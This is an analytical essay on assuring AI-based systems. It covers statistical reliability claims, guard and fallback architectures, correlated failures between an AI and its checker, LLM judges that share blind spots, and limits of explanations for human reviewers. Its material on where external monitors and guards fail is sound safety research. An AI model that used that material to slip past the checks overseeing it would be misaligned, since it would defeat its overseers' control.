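| Prior probability of no relevant fault (θ) | Next n cases | Next 10n cases | Next 100n cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.953 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

As the assessor looks further ahead, the chance of survival in each row falls towards the prior probability that the system can't fail. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that the system can't fail already gives it a 95 percent chance of survival before any testing, and the clean test raises this only to 96.4 percent for the next 10n cases. The tenfold extrapolation that Bloomfield and Rushby quote is correct, but most of the confidence comes from examining the design.

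They use it to justify putting a system into service in stages, which the field calls confidence bootstrapping. A new aircraft type might fly only 10⁵ hours in its first year, which would require 10⁴ hours of testing beforehand. The first year's experience then supports more flight hours in the second year, with more aircraft. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider some practice of this kind inevitable for self-driving cars.

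Critics object that the first users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider it ethical if the initial risk is tolerable. With θ = 0.95, however, the worst-case chance of a catastrophic failure in the first year is 3.6 percent, which few passengers would tolerate. For an airliner, belief in the design would have to be much stronger.

### Why the prior is hard to justify for a learned model

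The proofs and code analysis that support a high θ for conventional software are of little help with a learned model, for the reasons Khlaaf gives. A more basic problem is that most learned models have already failed. An image classifier with 99.9 percent accuracy got one test case in 1,000 wrong. As Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, a single observed failure rules out the fault-free system. The simple version of the method then gives no useful guarantee, because the assessor has said nothing about how bad a faulty system might be. The worst case is a system that nearly always fails, so the guaranteed chance of survival drops to zero and no number of later successes can raise it.

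The assessor can avoid this problem by stating more beliefs, such as how likely the failure probability is to be below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad give an example in which the assessor knows almost nothing and considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the assessor uses that belief in full, 4,602 test cases without a failure are enough for a 99 percent chance that the next 46 will also be free of failures. If the assessor states only the probabilities of three broad ranges and assumes the worst within each, the same 99 percent chance requires 46,861 cases without a failure, or 52,320 cases with one failure.

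Without a strong prior, an assessor can claim only a little about a learned model. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that a design has no faults can use a test with no failures to support a claim about ten times as many future cases as were tested. For a learned model without such a prior, the assessor needs about 1,000 test cases for each future case the claim covers.

The prior could instead cover only the most dangerous failures. The X-ray model misjudges some images, but its developers might believe that it never overlooks a collapsed lung. They would need a reason for that belief besides the absence of such a case in the test, or they would be counting the same evidence twice. A small, conventional program that checks the model's output is a far better candidate for a high θ, but an engineer can multiply the two failure probabilities only if the program and the model fail independently.

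### Reliability claims for learned components

Several groups have tried to make quantitative claims about learned components anyway. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) start with a safety target for the whole vehicle. They use hazard analysis and fault trees to break it down into targets for the vehicle's parts, including one for the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong. Xingyu Zhao, who led the study of self-driving cars, co-wrote the paper.

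Dong and colleagues estimate that probability by combining the operational profile with robustness tests. They ask what proportion of the images in a small region the model gets wrong and how often images from that region turn up in use, rather than whether any small change to an image can alter the model's answer. A region full of errors matters little if its images never turn up in use. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. The method makes robustness scores useful to engineers, provided that someone can estimate the operational profile for inputs as complicated as camera images.

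Kläs and colleagues give the simpler example of a component that recognises stop signs. Its target is to miss fewer than 0.2 percent of signs without warning, with 99.99 percent confidence. On a test set of 100,000 images of stop signs from German roads, it may therefore miss no more than 148. The component can miss some signs and still meet the target because the target is modest and the test set is large. The car as a whole would need a stricter limit, which other information, such as a map, would help it meet.

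The records of past operation also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, it fails four times in 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would omit this difference. They found that even assuming the worst about the missing details can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

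Judging the monitor's decisions is difficult even with a good log. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what the car and other road users would have done without the braking, and their judgement depends on that simulation. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are correct.

### Language models and agents

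*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure, under a given operational profile. The method combines test results for different kinds of task, weighting each kind by how often users need it. Assessors can enter vague prior beliefs as ranges, and the method produces a range of reliability estimates.

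The group tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic that newer ones have since overtaken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 47 percent on two sets of programming tasks and 87 percent on two sets of reading questions. By a rough calculation from those scores, a user with nine reading tasks for every programming task would see the model succeed 83 percent of the time and complete ten tasks in a row about 16 percent of the time. With the proportions reversed, it would succeed 51 percent of the time and complete ten in a row about once in 800 attempts.

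The individual scores may be unreliable, because the paper's table ranks Claude Haiku 3.5 first on one reading test while its discussion of the results ranks it last. A more important limitation is that the group had no data on real use, so it set the profile by the sizes of the benchmark datasets. It also started a fresh session for every task. An AI agent that keeps notes and builds on its earlier work breaks the assumption that tasks are independent, since one mistake can spoil later ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents need a different kind of model.

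*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of agent reliability, drawn from safety-critical engineering and grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One of the consistency measures distinguishes between two agents that both have 50 percent accuracy. The first always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second succeeds on half its attempts at each task. An agent's score on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts that succeed, so the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.

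Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy across 15 models and two benchmarks, over 24 months of releases. Their use of "reliability" differs from the engineering one, since an agent that failed every task every time would get a perfect score for consistency. Their measures help diagnose how an agent fails, but don't give the probability that it will fail in a particular company's use. However, they follow engineering practice in keeping safety out of their overall score, because an average would obscure the risk from an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent.

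Researchers mostly at Anthropic have tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a typical safety evaluation has hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it usually refuses may occasionally get a dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a dangerous answer for each query in a small test. They then use the ten highest probabilities to extrapolate how high the highest would be in a much larger set of queries.

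They tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. That accuracy is impressive for an event nobody has yet observed, and good enough to warn a developer of a coming problem. But it is much too rough for certification, where a failure rate of one in 100,000 instead of one in a million could make the system unacceptable.

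### When the future differs from the test

All these calculations assume that future cases resemble the tested ones. The stop-sign component described by Kläs and colleagues might be used in France, or Germany might redesign its signs. Nobody can test every input outside the intended scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component fails on all of them. If such inputs make up 0.05 percent of cases, the permitted failure rate on German signs falls from 0.2 to about 0.15 percent. If they make up 0.2 percent, no test result on German signs can show that the component meets the target. Their share will probably grow with time, so the claim needs an expiry date.

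When a model is updated, evidence from the old version may not apply to the new one. Suppose the hospital reads 100 X-rays a day and its supplier replaces the model every three months. Each version handles about 9,000 images. Even if it gets all of them right, that gives only 59 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases, and the count starts again with the next version.

A new version of a program may be worse than the old one, even if the developers have just corrected a fault. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright, who considered a program that fails during testing and is then repaired. Keeping the failure on record and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the test from zero. Statisticians have since developed ways to carry evidence from one version to the next, but these depend on an argument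 that the new version is an improvement. That argument is harder to make for a retrained neural network, because its average score can rise even if it fails on cases that the old version handled correctly.

Adversaries undermine the calculation more thoroughly because they don't draw their cases at random. A failure probability of one in a million may be excellent for ordinary users, but an attacker whose program tries a million random variations has a 63 percent chance of finding a failure, and a better chance if the program learns from each attempt. Once the attacker publishes a query that works, anyone can use it, and the rarest case in the operational profile may become a common one.

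Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt, and Rabanser and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks. To make a claim about an adversary, a tester would have to estimate how much skill, time and money it takes to find a failure, which counting successes on random cases doesn't measure.

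## Building a safe system around an unreliable AI component

Even when nobody can show that a model fails rarely enough, an engineer can try to make its failures harmless. A second reader in a hospital and an interlock on train doors both limit the damage an unreliable component can do, without changing the component itself.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this idea to AI in the June 2025 version of their report. They contrast it with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, which means trying to assure the AI component itself through careful training, internal restrictions and automated examination. Engineers who take the dependability perspective trust the component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they understand thoroughly.

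A system's place on the spectrum between the two depends on how much credit its engineers give the AI in the assurance case. Suppose a self-driving car may cause no more than one crash in 10 million kilometres, and a separate guard checks every manoeuvre that the AI plans. If the engineers can justify a claim that the AI plans a dangerous manoeuvre at most once in 10,000 kilometres, the guard may miss one dangerous manoeuvre in 1,000. If they can only justify a claim of once in 100 kilometres, the guard may miss no more than one in 100,000. At the dependability end of the spectrum, they give the AI no credit, and the safety claim depends entirely on the guard.

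Engineers developed very similar methods years ago for using commercial off-the-shelf software in critical systems. As with AI, they had to use that software without good evidence of how its makers built it.

### Guards, fallbacks and partitions

A guard checks the output of another component while the system is running. When the AI proposes an action, the guard compares it with a safety rule and either allows it or blocks it and starts a fallback, such as stopping the vehicle. Engineers then have to show that the guard will recognise a dangerous action in the cases that actually arise and that the fallback will work, instead of showing in advance that the AI is right in every possible case.

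The fallback must itself be safe. A train can usually halt and wait for someone to take it out of service, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback must be able to fly the aircraft.

Partitioning protects the guard from the rest of the system. Engineers keep the safety-critical parts small, so that there is less to verify, and separate, so that a fault elsewhere can't spread to them. If the AI and its guard shared a computer, for example, the AI could use up the memory and disable the guard just when the car needed it.

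A guard also introduces new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to fire protection. If a building can't eliminate fuel or ignition sources, it needs a suppression system, and the engineers then have to consider how that system might fail.

### What the guard has to perceive

In Bloomfield and Rushby's simplest example, an AI flies a drone that counts as safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, or geofence. A conventional navigation system checks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave. Neither needs any AI, so engineers can verify both in the usual way. Even if the AI flies badly, the drone will stay inside the geofence, provided that the guidance system takes over early enough. However, these systems enforce only that one rule, so they would not protect a person standing inside the geofence.

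Designers can sometimes change the task so that the guard can handle it. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus needs AI to recognise cars and pedestrians on a shared road, but it can do without sophisticated perception on its own isolated track.

A car on an ordinary street is much harder to guard, because the guard can't check whether a manoeuvre is safe without data on where everyone else is. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this knowledge into two parts. The "domain model" covers how things move, including braking distances, tyre friction and human reaction times, and engineers can write and verify it by hand. The "local model" records the current positions of other vehicles and pedestrians. It is built from cameras and other sensors, usually with machine learning, and nobody yet knows how to provide strong assurance that it is accurate.

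If the guard takes its local model from the main system, it will approve driving into a pedestrian the main system has missed, even if the guard's physics is perfect.

### The cost of stepping in

One option is to give the guard a cruder local model that conventional software can build, for instance by using radar to detect that something solid is ahead. The guard doesn't need to identify the object, because all it can do is brake. Many cars already have automatic emergency braking of roughly this kind, though some versions use machine learning. A US rule will make it standard on passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029.

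Such a guard covers only some of the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on crashes at intersections. They also mention a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. But in the last second before a crash, a car can do little except brake or swerve, so a guard might do fairly well without distinguishing all the ways the danger could have arisen.

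False alarms can make even a good guard unacceptable. Suppose the AI plans one dangerous manoeuvre in a million, and the guard wrongly rejects one safe manoeuvre in 10,000. In a million manoeuvres, the car will brake needlessly about 100 times and for a real danger at most once. Each needless stop could cause a rear-end collision, and passengers won't tolerate many. Uber's one-second delay was a response to this problem. A less sensitive guard raises fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. To reduce both kinds of error, the guard needs better information, which in a car usually requires more AI.

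The main system also has to take the guard into account. It may correctly calculate that a manoeuvre is safe and still have to choose another, because the first would set off the emergency brake. Engineers therefore can't simply add a guard to a finished car.

A car that stops to avoid one hazard can create another, for example by blocking a fire engine. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

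### Several layers

Emergency shutdown is a crude intervention, so nuclear power stations try a gentler one first. The operational control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant drifts towards a limit, a second system brings it back while it continues to operate. If the plant exceeds a safety limit, a shutdown system stops it. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, while the second system almost certainly reduces the number of expensive emergency shutdowns.

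Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same for cars. In one of their examples, the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would treat it as an obstacle and stop the car abruptly. A middle layer, with its own AI perception, changes lanes early as a precaution, without trying to identify the object. This layer needs only modest assurance, because its purpose is to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

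They also suggest fitting several conventional backups, each for particular driving conditions. Radar and hard braking might suit dense traffic, while a longer-range camera and gentler deceleration might suit a motorway. Another verified component would have to recognise the conditions and select the right backup.

The table compares some of these arrangements when the main AI overlooks a pedestrian.

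| Arrangement | Likely result |
|---|---|
| AI alone | The car doesn't react |
| AI and a guard with the same local model | The guard approves the manoeuvre |
| AI and a conventional emergency brake | The car brakes hard and late, if the brake's sensors detect her |
| AI, a middle layer with separate perception, and the brake | The car may slow down early, and the brake remains in reserve |

The layers are also useful before anything goes wrong. Engineers might require the car to keep a metre away from pedestrians, although coming closer rarely causes an accident. If one car often breaks this rule, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the argument that it is safe is probably flawed.

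However, the last layer's task is harder than one might infer from its test results. It acts only when the others have failed, so the cases that reach it are not a random sample. If both AI layers fail in fog, fog will be far more common in the cases the emergency brake handles than in its tests.

### When both checks fail together

Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the failure probabilities of two layers and conclude that, if each fails once in 10,000 cases, both will fail together only once in 100 million. Their reason is that some situations are difficult for any system. As an example, they describe a human driver in San Francisco who hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a robotaxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Two companies could build their perception systems separately and still both leave that situation out of their training data.

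The size of the error depends on how far the difficult cases overlap. Let a(x) be the probability that check A fails on case x, and b(x) the same for check B. If neither check affects the other, both fail on that case with probability a(x)b(x). The average over all the cases that arise in use is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if cases that are difficult for check A also tend to be difficult for check B. It is zero if a case's difficulty for one check is unrelated to its difficulty for the other. Multiplying the two checks' failure probabilities gives the correct probability that both fail only when the covariance is zero.

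Suppose two checks, A and B, each fail on about 1 percent of cases overall. Each fails with probability 0.9 on the hardest 1 percent of cases and about once in 1,000 on the rest. The hardest cases contribute 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081 to the probability that both checks fail, and the rest add only about a millionth. If the checks were independent across all cases, that probability would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the actual probability is about 81 times as high. B therefore catches only about 19 percent of A's failures, whereas an engineer who assumed independence would expect it to catch 99 percent.

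The covariance can also be negative. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies a model by Littlewood and Miller to neural networks. In that model, different design methods make different cases difficult. The last row of the table shows what happens in the example if the hardest 1 percent of cases for one check doesn't overlap with the hardest 1 percent for the other.

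| Hardest cases | Both checks fail, per million cases |
|---|---|
| The same for both checks | 8,101 |
| Unrelated (independent failures) | 100 |
| A different group for each check | 19 |

Each check fails on 1 percent of cases in every row, so testing the checks separately can't show which row applies. The individual failure rates only establish that the probability of both failing is between zero and 1 percent.

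Overlapping failures do harm when one component is there to catch the other's mistakes, but they help when both components must succeed. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which derives an equivalent formula for AI agents, points out that when failures overlap, the independence calculation overestimates the chance that at least one of two components fails. If the two checks in the example were instead two steps of a task that must both succeed, the task would fail 1.2 percent of the time with the same hard cases, and 2 percent with independent failures.

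### Evidence from redundant software

Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, the versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software* provides a mathematical framework for such coincident errors, based on the idea that people who never communicate can still make similar mistakes because the same parts of the problem are difficult for all of them.

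AI coding agents show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applies the statistical test from the Knight–Leveson experiment to programs written by AI agents. Most of the programs never failed, but the failures of the others were not independent. Groups of programs failed on the same inputs even when different agents had written them in different programming languages.

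A second version can still be useful. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's review, *Modelling software design diversity*, finds clear evidence that diversity improves reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much. It is also hard to work out how reliable any particular pair of versions is. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with conventional software, where the gains may be significant but are usually well below what they would be if the versions failed independently.

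Engineers can at least test whether two checks fail independently. In 10,000 cases, the two checks in the worked example would fail together about 81 times, compared with an expected one time if their failures were independent. Confirming a very low joint failure rate takes far more testing. By the rule for clean test runs, engineers would need about 300 million cases without a joint failure to support a claimed rate of one in 100 million.

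A simple guard can avoid this problem. Suppose the engineers are 95 percent confident that a small, conventional guard has no faults. A faultless guard never fails, and in the worst case a faulty one fails every time the AI does. If the AI fails once in 1,000 cases, the probability that both fail is then at most 0.001 × 0.05, or one in 20,000. Multiplying is valid here because whether the guard has a fault is already settled before the next case arrives. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such "possibly perfect" guards can support very strong claims. The argument works for the drone's geofence, but not for a guard that relies on a learned model, because the model almost certainly has faults.

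### When the checker is another model

Conventional guards can check some of what a language model produces. If a hospital uses one to draw up the nurses' rota, an ordinary program can verify that every shift has enough staff and every nurse enough rest, regardless of how the model arrived at the rota. Bloomfield and Rushby note that analysis tools and simulators can often check plans, schedules, designs and program code in this way. A tool can also return its error messages to the model, which then generates new versions until one passes.

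Such a check catches only the problems its rules cover. A rota can satisfy every rule and still leave a ward with nobody who has worked there before. A design can also be too unusual for the tool to analyse, as might happen if a model proposed an aeroplane whose left and right sides were different.

Some checks compare a model's outputs with each other. For example, a bank could submit the same loan application several times, changing only the applicant's race or gender, and see whether the decision changes. This provides some evidence about bias, but it can't show that the decision was sensible.

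A narrow purpose also helps. A medical advice service doesn't need to send its language model questions about chemical weapons, so its builders can block them.

Conventional programs, however, cannot tell a good answer from a bad one for much of what people ask a language model to do. If the hospital asks for a summary of a patient's complaint, a checker would have to understand the complaint to notice that the summary left out the most important part. In practice the checker is a person, whose attention may lapse, or another model.

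Using models from different companies adds less diversity than it might seem to, because their mistakes overlap heavily. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after allowing for whether the same company had built them.

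This matters for checking because a model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. In their data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. They also underrated more accurate ones, since a judge can't recognize the right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. A guard would therefore miss errors when the main model is weaker than the guard and raise false alarms when the main model is stronger.

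Newer models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. If two models each have an error rate of 8 percent and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on nearly 5 percent of pairs, compared with 0.6 percent if their errors were independent. The second model would therefore repeat about 60 percent of the first one's mistakes.

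Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges, the effective number is 1.4. The formula measures how much independent information the panel provides, but it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

Adding weaker models to a panel makes it more diverse, but not necessarily more accurate. A panel of six frontier models had an effective size of 1.9, and adding five open-weight models, whose errors overlapped little with theirs, raised it to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5 percent of pairs, while the three frontier judges alone were right on 93.3 percent.

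The overlap among the frontier models also barely changed when the researchers controlled for how difficult each pair was for the open-weight models. The frontier models seem to share blind spots of their own, though the experiment doesn't show why.

Changing the type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that the errors of language models are correlated with those of another kind of automated judge. This evidence is weaker because the paper tested only two models of the other kind.

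All these experiments measured how well models choose or grade answers. A checker that looks for one specific danger, such as a request to transfer money to an unknown account, might share fewer of the main model's mistakes. But a company that wants to claim a safety benefit from such a checker needs to measure how often the checker misses the main model's actual errors, not just its average accuracy.

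### Using AI safely without aligning it

In their October 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that "we should stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI" and that engineers should instead build systems that use AI safely. They want policymakers to encourage or require external monitoring, diversity, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly for high-risk uses. They also want developers to provide interfaces that let customers attach their own checks.

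They consider alignment intractable partly because a language model has huge numbers of defects, each extremely rare. In their longer report, they borrow an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 serious faults that each cause a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the developers of the first system will have seen all its faults and can correct them, but the developers of the second will have seen only 1 percent of theirs. If language models resemble the second system, correcting the faults that developers find will hardly make another failure less likely.

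This is a good argument against relying on training alone, but it also applies to many guards. A guard that is itself a language model presumably has a huge number of rare defects too. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor", but they don't explain how anyone could demonstrate this for an open-ended task.

The obvious objection to the position paper is that an external check can't cover tasks whose correct output nobody can specify. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's own examples, someone told ChatGPT to imagine that it was an assistance robot watching a woman leave a supermarket. She was carrying several bags and reaching for a small child's hand as they neared the car park. Asked how it would help, ChatGPT explained why offering to carry some bags was better than taking the child's hand. No engineer would have written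 a rule for that situation, so whether the robot does the right thing depends on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby find the answer impressive, but don't accept it as a reason to rely on the model elsewhere.

Lack of context causes a similar problem, because a guard that monitors requests to rewrite a text can't tell whether the model is helping a non-native speaker or a plagiarist. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that guards based on general rules can provide only weak assurance. They also consider it infeasible to guard artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level or above across a wide range of tasks. For such systems, they consider whether the AI's goals align with ours. Although they think AGI is remote, turning to alignment here is hard to reconcile with telling everyone to stop working on it.

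The disagreement is smaller than the slogan suggests, because the probability of harm is the product of two factors:

P(harm) = P(model errs) × P(guard misses the error, given that the model errs)

The second factor is so small for the drone that engineers can ignore the first. But a checker that misses 60 percent of a language model's errors reduces the harm by less than half, so most of the safety has to come from the model. I think Bloomfield and Rushby are right about the drone and any task that a simple guard can check. Their advice would be bad for a general-purpose assistant, at least until someone builds a much better checker. The position paper calls work on improving models "welcome and necessary", though insufficient.

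The reply is also limited, because it shows that the model's behaviour matters but not that anybody can guarantee that behaviour. OpenAI itself judged the Hugging Face break-in to be as much a failure of alignment as of security, which supports working on both.

Developers already combine the two approaches to some extent. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how developers train models with feedback from human reviewers, or from a second AI system that applies a written list of principles. Developers also add guardrails, and some AI frameworks allow an application to call external tools that check its reasoning. Guardrails inside the model, however, depend on the same perception and picture of the world as the answers they are supposed to check. They have the same weakness as the car's guard that overlooks whatever the main system overlooks.

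Bloomfield and Rushby fear that better models could lead to less dependable products, as companies trust the models more and remove the external checks. Suppose an external check catches nine in ten of a model's errors, and a new version of the model makes half as many. If the company then removes the check, five times as many errors will get through as before.

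## What explanations contribute to safety

A person who reviews a model's output before anyone acts on it is also an external check. Explainability researchers hope that this reviewer will catch more errors if they can see why the model gave its answer. Developers can use explanations to look for faults before release, and investigators can use them to work out what caused an accident. An explanation that works for one of these jobs may be useless for another, because a developer can spend a week on it, while a doctor reviewing an output on a ward may have 20 seconds.

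| Job | What must be true for it to reduce risk | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers find faults | The explanation reflects what the model really uses, including things nobody suspected, and the developers then fix the fault | Plant faults in some models, then count how many of these the developers reject and how many sound models they reject |
| Operators catch wrong outputs | The explanation looks different when the output is wrong, and the operator has the time, knowledge and authority to act on it | Show explanations to a random half of the operators, include wrong outputs, and count overrides of right and wrong advice separately |
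| Investigators reconstruct an accident | The explanation describes the version of the model that was running and the input it received, and someone changes the system afterwards | Stage a failure with a known cause and count how many teams of investigators find it |

An explanation helps an operator correct a model's error only if several steps all succeed. Suppose the explanation shows a sign of trouble for 80 percent of the model's errors. The operator reads 70 percent of those explanations in time, understands the problem in 70 percent of the ones they read, and changes the decision in 80 percent of the cases they understand. The explanations then correct 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 31 percent, of the errors. If explanations showed a sign of trouble for every error, this would rise only to 39 percent.

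Most explanation methods that researchers have tested are applied to a finished model. LIME, a well-known example, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and records the model's answer for each. It then fits a simple formula to those answers, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula shows which features pushed the answer up or down. Because the alterations are random, running LIME twice can produce two different explanations (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*). For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the regions that most affected the answer.

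### Finding faults before release

Explanations have exposed some faults in AI models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. Examining how the model worked showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. An accuracy test on the same records wouldn't have exposed this, because the visits presumably tended to precede deaths. But the predictions could go wrong if the pattern of visits changed, and doctors might then act too late.

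Anyone can see that a priest's visit is a bad reason for a medical prediction. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help when nobody knows what to look for. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. The models learned to rely on the tag. When the researchers added it to an image that a model had put in another age group, the model switched to "pre-puberty" more than 85 percent of the time. The researchers repeated this with a striped pattern and a blurred background, and with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

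The heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when an image contained it and the model relied on it. However, they also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it, so a developer could reject a sound model. The heatmaps were unreliable for the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there. If a developer looked only at images without the tag, the explanations did not clearly show that the model had a problem.

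Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers for models that relied on a false signal.

| Explanation | Participants without a warning about false signals | Participants with a warning |
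|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for concepts chosen in advance | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for participants who had no warning. That is slightly overstated, since all three types of explanation lowered the median rating of the flawed models by a point. But the median fell only to 3, the middle of the scale, and participants who saw the influential training images also gave sound models a 3, so they hadn't identified the flawed ones. Only participants who had both a warning and the concept scores rated the flawed models negatively.

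This result may not hold for every method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanation methods on this task and argues that some may reveal false signals that nobody suspected. Until developers know which methods do so reliably, explanations are safer for checking suspected false signals than for finding new ones.

Hazard analysis can give developers specific suspicions to test. After the analysis of the Dutch sepsis model, for example, they could test whether the model depends on signs that appear only once a doctor suspects sepsis. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests another approach that doesn't require a specific suspicion. Developers separate a model's correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct all-clears, then compare which features contributed most in each group. The checklist warns that these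 features may overlap between groups, since a model can make right and wrong predictions for much the same reasons.

### Catching a wrong answer in time

For operators, the important question is whether they can tell good advice from bad. Suppose a model is right with probability q, the operator accepts a share a of its correct advice, and the operator overrides a share r of its wrong advice. If each decision has only two possible answers, the two together are right with probability

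qa + (1 − q)r

An explanation that makes operators trust a system more leads them to accept more of its correct outputs but reject fewer of its incorrect ones. An explanation that makes them more suspicious has the opposite effect. An explanation helps operators tell correct outputs from incorrect ones only if it raises one of these two rates without lowering the other by as much.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75 percent of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, or 30.5 percent in total. They therefore accepted 72 percent of the correct advice and overrode 39 percent of the wrong advice, which gives a joint accuracy of about 64 percent, lower than if they had always agreed with the AI. Their overrides still stopped some of the AI's errors, which could justify the extra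 mistakes if the AI's errors were far more dangerous than theirs. Richer interfaces changed how often participants followed the advice but didn't help them tell correct advice from wrong advice.

That agrees with the main earlier experiment on doctors and other clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. An ordinary model gave advice on three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased gave advice on the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray.

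*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, reports that one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The heatmaps showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density. The table shows how the clinicians' accuracy changed from a baseline of 73.0 percent.

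| Source of the advice | Advice alone | Advice with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to biased advice (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, but even 7.2 points would be less than two-thirds of the loss. On their estimates, advice without heatmaps improves diagnosis overall only if fewer than about one case in five gets biased advice. A hospital wouldn't normally know that share, because it would have corrected the model had it known about the bias.

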